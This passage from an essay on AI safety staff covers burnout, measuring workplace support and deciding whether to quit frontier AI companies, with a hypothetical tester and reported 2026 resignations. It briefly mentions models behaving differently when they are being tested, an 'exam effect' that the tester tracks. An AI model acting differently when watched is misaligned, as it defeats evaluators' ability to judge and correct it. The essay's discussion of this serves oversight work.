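But exhausted people also make worse judgements and raise objections less effectively. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues allowed 35 healthy adults four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks, and kept 13 others awake for three nights. Those allowed six hours or less got steadily worse at tests of attention, memory and simple sums, and by the end some did as badly as people who had gone without sleep for up to two nights. They barely noticed the decline, because they felt only slightly sleepier than before. The experiment didn't test moral judgement, and being tired isn't the same as being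 burned out. But noticing that a model behaves differently when it is being tested takes this kind of attention. A tired tester is also more likely to send a careless memo or lose her temper in a meeting that could have changed the release date. She may stay in a bad job because she doesn't have the energy to look for another.

The critics have a good case against a company that pays for counselling and won't explain its decisions, but a much weaker one against Ruth's getting treatment, since her insomnia has never led to an extra week of testing. Once she feels better, she can check whether she still thinks the launch was wrong. If she does and now argues the point more clearly, the support has helped her and perhaps the company too. If she has only stopped minding, she should reread what she wrote when she joined, or ask a friend outside the company to read it with her.

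### Telling whether support works

Companies tend to judge support by how many people stay. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, and each year ten leave and the staff send 30 written objections. Their average exhaustion is 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6. After one support programme, only four people leave, but exhaustion stays at 3.5 and objections fall to ten. After a different programme, 12 people leave, but exhaustion falls to 2.5 and objections stay at 30. A company that measured only retention would choose the first programme, even though its main effect was to get unhappy people to stay and stop objecting.

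Average scores can also mislead. If 20 of the 100 score 5 for exhaustion and the rest score 2, the average is 2.6. If half of the exhausted people leave, the average falls to 2.3 even though nobody feels better, so the surveys have to include people who have recently left.

| What to measure | Encouraging result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion and moral distress, including among recent leavers | Both fall | Distress also falls when people stop caring |
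| Written objections that get a reasoned answer on time | Nearly all of them | Managers paste in the same reasons every time |
| Decisions that change after an objection | Several a year, some of them costly | Managers give way only on trifles |
| Pay and promotion of people who objected or declined a project | Much the same as their colleagues' | There may be too few people to compare |
| Whether people feel they could afford to leave | More say yes, including those who stay | Staff tell the company what it wants to hear |

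A company could also introduce a change in stages. It might choose six of 12 teams by lot to get protected time in January, give it to the other six in July, and compare the two groups in June. Drawing lots would stop keen managers from putting their own teams first. With only 12 teams, the comparison would detect only a large effect, but it would still be more informative than asking people whether they enjoyed the time off.

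The same trial could check whether rested people judge better. Someone outside the teams could hide a weakness in a test model, give all 12 teams the usual three weeks to find it, and count how many do.

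## Deciding whether to leave, and what leaving costs

With good support, Ruth may recover her health and still think that her company shouldn't release models after three weeks of testing. She has kept her job through six launches she objected to, and must now decide whether to stay for a seventh. Several well-known researchers have made that decision since 2024. They had different objections, and some had tried much harder than others to change their companies before deciding.

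### Six resignations

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). OpenAI had publicly promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but he also complained that the team was "struggling for compute", according to *AI Culture*, an anonymous web page that matches what Leike posted at the time. His quarrel was mostly with OpenAI, so a rival could offer him what he lacked there, and he joined Anthropic 13 days after resigning.

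Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month earlier because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He had urged its leaders to change course, and they had agreed but changed little. Moving to a competitor with similar plans would not have helped much. He later started a group that forecasts how AI may develop.

Mrinank Sharma's reasons for leaving Anthropic in February 2026 are less clear. Entrepreneur notes that he did not give a specific one. In his letter to colleagues, he mentioned pressure "to set aside what matters most" and a world in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises, according to Futurism's *Doom and Gloom*. He left to study poetry. A colleague who wanted to act on the letter would not know which of Anthropic's decisions to examine, and it is unclear whether Anthropic could have kept him.

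Zoë Hitzig's objection was much narrower. She resigned from OpenAI two days after Sharma's announcement, in a New York Times essay about the company's plans for advertising. She feared that OpenAI would come under pressure to exploit what people had confided to ChatGPT, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. Alex Turner also left over a specific decision, Google DeepMind's deal with the Pentagon. A company can, at least in principle, reverse such decisions, and the people who stay can check whether it has.

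Jacob Coxon objected to the race between AI companies. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). But he told The Wall Street Journal, in an interview that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried, that he had come to believe no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together. Anthropic could not have met that objection by changing its own behaviour.

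Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and had signed the July letter on pacing AI development. He doesn't seem to have argued much inside either company. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. No manager at Anthropic had the power to stop OpenAI or China, so a critic who said he left before giving internal argument a fair try would have a weaker case than against somebody who wanted a longer test window.

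Accounts differ on how long he was at Anthropic. He told Axios he had been there for four months, and the three years he mentioned elsewhere include his time at OpenAI. Fortune, in its headline on an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), attributed all three years to Anthropic, although the report did not. He therefore had fairly long experience of the industry when he resigned, but little of it was at Anthropic.

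### How doubts turn into a decision

The sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun, interviewed 185 people who had left an important role, including former doctors and other former nuns. In *Becoming an Ex* (1988) she described a common sequence. People first had doubts, then looked at alternatives, then reached a turning point, and afterward had to work out who they were without the role. The turning point was sometimes a serious event and sometimes a small one that added to many others. Outsiders often saw only the turning point and thought the decision was sudden.

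By his own account, Coxon noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team left, including Kokotajlo. A friend tried to persuade him to stop working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, because it might be dangerous for the world. He carried on, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. According to 不懂经, a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year settled the matter. Coxon recalls that some of those involved no longer expected governments to act in time, and expected even less from international cooperation.

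He had an exit condition, though as far as anyone has reported, he never wrote it down. His willingness to keep working depended on a belief about governments, and he quit when he lost that belief. If he remembers this correctly, he quit because he changed his mind, not because his values had drifted. His plan at that point was to stop taking part, resign, probably tell people, and then do something he hadn't thought of yet.

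Coxon's account and those of Ebaugh's interviewees may be neater in hindsight than the events were, but the sequence is still a useful warning for Ruth. If she finds herself writing a resignation letter because a manager forgot to invite her to a meeting, she should ask whether she would still want to leave if he apologised. If the six launches are the real reason, it doesn't matter much that the meeting made her angry enough to act.

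### What people give up

Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that this left him with nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has a financial interest through his OpenAI shares, though predictions of human extinction seem unlikely to raise their price. Leaving can also affect health insurance and immigration status. An American employee may lose her insurance just when she needs a therapist, although she can usually keep the same plan for up to 18 months if she pays the full premium. A foreigner on the common H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country, so she has reason to consult an immigration lawyer before she talks to her manager.

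Losing one's colleagues can be harder. Someone interviewed by New York Magazine compared leaving a frontier company to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was now nothing, and asking who would protect him. After a few years, a researcher's friends, reputation and daily conversations may depend on her job. When she leaves, she also loses her short answer to people who ask what she does. People may describe a researcher as "formerly of OpenAI" for longer than she worked there. Ebaugh found that people went on defining themselves by the role they had left, and that others kept treating them as if they still had it.

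Researchers lose access to internal information on the day they leave. If launches continued at the pace David Robinson experienced at OpenAI, a tester who left would miss three within a year. Journalists might still introduce her as an insider, so she should tell them which model she last worked on.

She also loses the feeling of control that Coxon said came from being present. In a 1975 experiment, Ellen Langer sold office workers lottery tickets for a dollar each and later asked how much they would sell them for. Those who had picked their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96, though picking a ticket doesn't change the odds. Ruth has more influence over a launch than the workers had over the lottery, but part of the control she would miss may be illusory. She can estimate how much by listing the decisions from the past year that would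 have gone differently without her.

People may, however, overestimate how unhappy they will be after they leave. The economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job, could toss a coin. They made more than 20,000 tosses. In results published in 2021, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make it, and for important decisions they were also happier six months later than those whose coin came up for staying put. This suggests that people who are almost exactly undecided tend to be too cautious, though the participants had chosen to let a website toss a coin for them, many never answered the later questions, and their happiness doesn't show whether a resignation makes AI safer.

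### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he found that leaving could also cost him shares he had already earned. The company told departing staff that they had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The release contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date and forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he and his family had.

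Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, the same week that Leike resigned. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that it should never have been in the paperwork. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity and bore Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but it was his job to know what they said. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The company also released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where it had also promised not to disparage them.

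Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back any equity was probably true, but it is little evidence of whether the threat to do so worked. If everyone signs, a company never has to carry out its threat. Suppose 50 people leave, 49 sign, and the company lets the other one keep his shares. It has taken back nothing, and 49 people can't criticise it. Former OpenAI employees who signed also couldn't mention the agreement, so a journalist in 2023 had no way to tell a contented one from one who was afraid of losing equity. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence of what they thought.

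A researcher who is leaving should take the exit papers home unsigned and find out what she gets for signing, whether she already owns it, and what happens if she doesn't sign by the deadline. Her own lawyer can usually answer these questions in an hour or two. Some restrictions may also be in the contract she signed when she joined, as Google DeepMind staff discovered, and refusing to sign anything new won't remove those.

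### The health of whistleblowers

In 2019 Peter van der Velden and colleagues published one of the few studies to measure whistleblowers' mental health with a standard questionnaire. About 85 per cent of the 27 Dutch whistleblowers they studied had severe or very severe symptoms of at least one kind, such as anxiety, depression, distrust of other people or sleeping problems, and 48 per cent reached clinical levels. These problems were much more common among the whistleblowers than in the general population.

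The figures are alarming but imprecise. Forty-eight per cent of 27 is 13 people, and even if van der Velden and colleagues had picked the 27 at random from all Dutch whistleblowers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 31 to 66 per cent. Whistleblowers who came through unharmed may also have been less interested in taking part.

A more serious limitation is that nobody measured these people's health before they reported wrongdoing, so some may already have been ill. Seeing the wrongdoing or reporting it could also have made them ill, as could the retaliation, legal dispute or loss of a career that many of them probably went through afterward. Measuring the effect of speaking up would require following three groups of people who saw similar wrongdoing, one that reported it, one that left quietly, and one that stayed and kept quiet, which might not be doing well either.

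The study also probably doesn't apply to someone like Coxon. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say to each other in private. Newspapers went on using it anyway, as in The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He also spoke out only after leaving, when his employer could no longer demote him or freeze him out. Ruth would resemble the Dutch whistleblowers more closely if she reported the hospital attack to a regulator while keeping her job. In that case she should arrange a lawyer, a therapist and some savings before filing the report, because doing so afterwards may be much harder.

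### Whether to go

If Ruth had listed her conditions for leaving, she could start by checking whether any had been met. A met condition wouldn't oblige her to leave, but she would then need a reason to stay rather than a reason to go, preferably one she would have accepted when she wrote the list. She never wrote such a list, but she could write one now for the next launch and give it to a friend. This should not become a way to put off a decision she has in effect already made.

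If a doctor thinks the job is making Ruth ill, and neither sick leave nor treatment has helped, she should leave even if her work is valuable and none of her exit conditions has been met. But severe depression can make every option look hopeless, so where she can, she should take sick leave first, because she can come back from it, and resign later if she still wants to.

Ruth's two remaining considerations, whether she has a realistic way left to change things and whether she has something better to do, are easier to weigh together. Suppose an independent evaluator offers her a job and will hold it for three months. She values a year there at 1 unit of good, and a year in her present job, with its three-week tests, at 0.4. She has never taken her case to the board, but could do so in those three months. If the board gave evaluators longer test windows, she thinks a year in her present job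 would be worth 3 units, and she would stay for two more years.

If she leaves now, the next two and a quarter years are worth 2.25 units. If she tries the board first, the three months that takes are worth 0.1. The two years after that are worth 6 if she wins, and 2 if she loses and moves to the evaluator. With a chance *p* of winning, the expected total is 2.1 + 4*p*, which exceeds 2.25 if *p* is above about 4 per cent. So even a fairly small chance justifies one more attempt. But if those three months would harm her health, and she counts the harm as 0.25 units, *p* has to be above 10 per cent.

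The same calculation can keep her there for years. When the board says no, she may think of appealing to the safety committee, then to a new director, and each time a 5 per cent chance of success will seem enough to justify staying. It is enough only if she really wins about one such attempt in twenty, and she has lost six so far. Before she goes to the board, she should decide that this attempt will be her last and tell the evaluator when she will start.

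Ruth should also compare her job with the actual offer, not an ideal one. An evaluator may have even less time with each model than she has now, and no way to make a company listen. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to audit AI companies, because he doesn't think they should audit themselves. He can now criticise them in public, but he gave up inside access and needs their cooperation to regain some of it. Ruth may also misjudge a new job in its first months. Wendy Boswell and colleagues followed American managers for five years and reported in 2005 that those who changed jobs were most satisfied just after the move and less satisfied later. Ruth should wait a year before advising her old colleagues to follow her.

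### Leaving quietly, leaving publicly, or refusing some work

| | Quiet exit | Public exit | Staying and refusing some work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her part in the launches | Ends | Ends | Ends only for the work she refuses |
| What managers learn | Whatever she tells them in private | Her reasons, along with everyone else | Exactly which task she objects to |
| What outsiders learn | Almost nothing | As much as she may lawfully say | Usually nothing |
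| Main risk to her | Regret at having kept silent | Attacks, and losing control of the story | Managers stop giving her work that matters |
| Can she choose differently later? | Yes, she can still speak | No | Yes, she can still leave |

Leaving quietly keeps the most options open. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, apparently without much public notice. After Coxon's post, Benton wrote on X that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than people and "we may not survive this". By then he had a new job and a large audience. But a researcher who waits to speak may never find the right moment, and what they know becomes dated in the meantime.

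Someone who leaves publicly can't predict how many people will listen. In Lichtenberg's comparison, Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, Leike's had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about a million in its first two days, although Leike and Sharma were much more senior and Coxon had almost no online presence. Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was timing, because Americans had turned against data centres during 2026 and were ready to hear bad news about AI. He adds that people may believe a spreading claim because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his warning more credible than Leike's. Since a researcher can't predict her audience, she should write a resignation letter she would be content with even if only 2,000 people read it.

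Public attention brings its own problems. Some AI enthusiasts accused Coxon of joining a coordinated plot to win regulations that would favour the biggest companies. He says he decided on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and that they helped to spread his message. Both can be true, but a record of who gave advice and when could help someone who wants to avoid the same accusation. Sympathetic readers also simplified what he had said. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* had to explain that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He had planned to leave the industry altogether, but by October talking about it had become much of what he did. That month he told New York City's council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current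 path.

Staying and refusing some work gets less attention than resigning, but it may suit more people. Even Coxon, who quit, urged researchers to think about the consequences of their work and suggested they take "this moment to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Ruth could keep testing models but refuse to sign any summary that leaves out her doubts.

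The effect of her refusal to sign depends on who else can sign. If the company needs a signature from one of three qualified testers, and the other two share her view, her refusal could delay a launch. If her manager can sign instead, the launch goes ahead on the same day. She may still be right to refuse, because signing things she didn't believe harmed her last time. But in that case she is protecting her own integrity, and she shouldn't count the refusal as a contribution to safety when she next weighs staying against leaving.

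### What happens to the people who stay

Departures can lower a company's average concern, just as they can lower its average exhaustion score, even if nobody who stays has changed. Suppose 100 staff rate their concern about the company's course from 0 to 10. Twenty say 9 and the other 80 say 5, so the average is 5.8. If ten of the most concerned leave, the average falls to 5.4, and it stays at 5.4 if the company replaces them with ten people who say 5.

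The average changes only a little, but the share of very worried people falls from 20 per cent to about 11. If only the very worried write objections, and each writes two a year, managers now receive 20 a year instead of 40, and could sincerely report that the mood had improved.

Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024. The company dissolved its superalignment team after Leike resigned. That August, Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated in an interview with Fortune that roughly half of the about 30 people who had once worked there on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had left. OpenAI later hired others, and the three safety researchers it fired in 2026 had been objecting vigorously, so the loss of worried staff wasn't permanent.

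A resignation may also make the colleagues who stay more committed or more likely to quit. David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter studied fast-food restaurants and reported in 1985 that the closer employees had been to the people who quit, the more satisfied and committed they became afterwards. Perhaps they heard fewer complaints, or felt a need to justify staying. In 1986, Krackhardt and Porter reported that resignations clustered among employees who saw one another as having similar roles. A restaurant is a poor model of an AI company, but both reactions are easy to imagine on Ruth's team. After hearing that Ruth is leaving, one tester might start looking for another job, while another might feel more satisfied in hers.

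A public exit may also prompt people to say what they already believed. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon, which began "Jacob is correct here". The Washington Times (2026) concluded that the resignation had prompted two other Anthropic employees to give their own warnings. Fortune also counted Joe Benton among the Anthropic staff who backed Coxon, but he had already left, so his statement is not evidence about people who stayed.

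Other insiders had spoken before Coxon did. Hours earlier, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had posted, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had published his warning just before that, and the July letter was already public. *AI 185 preference cascade*, a newsletter post from the same week, says people were already starting to admit what they thought and Coxon turned this into an avalanche. That seems about right. Hubinger was replying directly to Coxon, so the resignation almost certainly affected when he spoke and how many people heard him. It is much less clear that he would otherwise have kept quiet for long.

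In the example with 100 staff, such an effect could make up for the loss. If the ten departures led 20 of the 80 moderately worried people to write one objection a year each, managers would again receive 40. The 20 wouldn't have to be more worried than before, since they might only have learned that their colleagues agreed with them. But ten quiet exits would probably not have that effect, and ten public ones might not either if hardly anyone noticed. An exit can also take years to influence someone. Coxon noticed Kokotajlo's departure in 2024, stayed at OpenAI for about two more years, and then went to work for a competitor before he quit.

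Whichever way she leaves, Ruth can do something about this before she goes. She can tell her team her reasons in person, within the limits of her contract, so they don't have to guess. She can give her notes on the exam effect to a colleague who has the authority to use them, and ask another to raise the matter at the next launch review. If nobody is willing, she will at least know how much of the objecting she had been doing alone.
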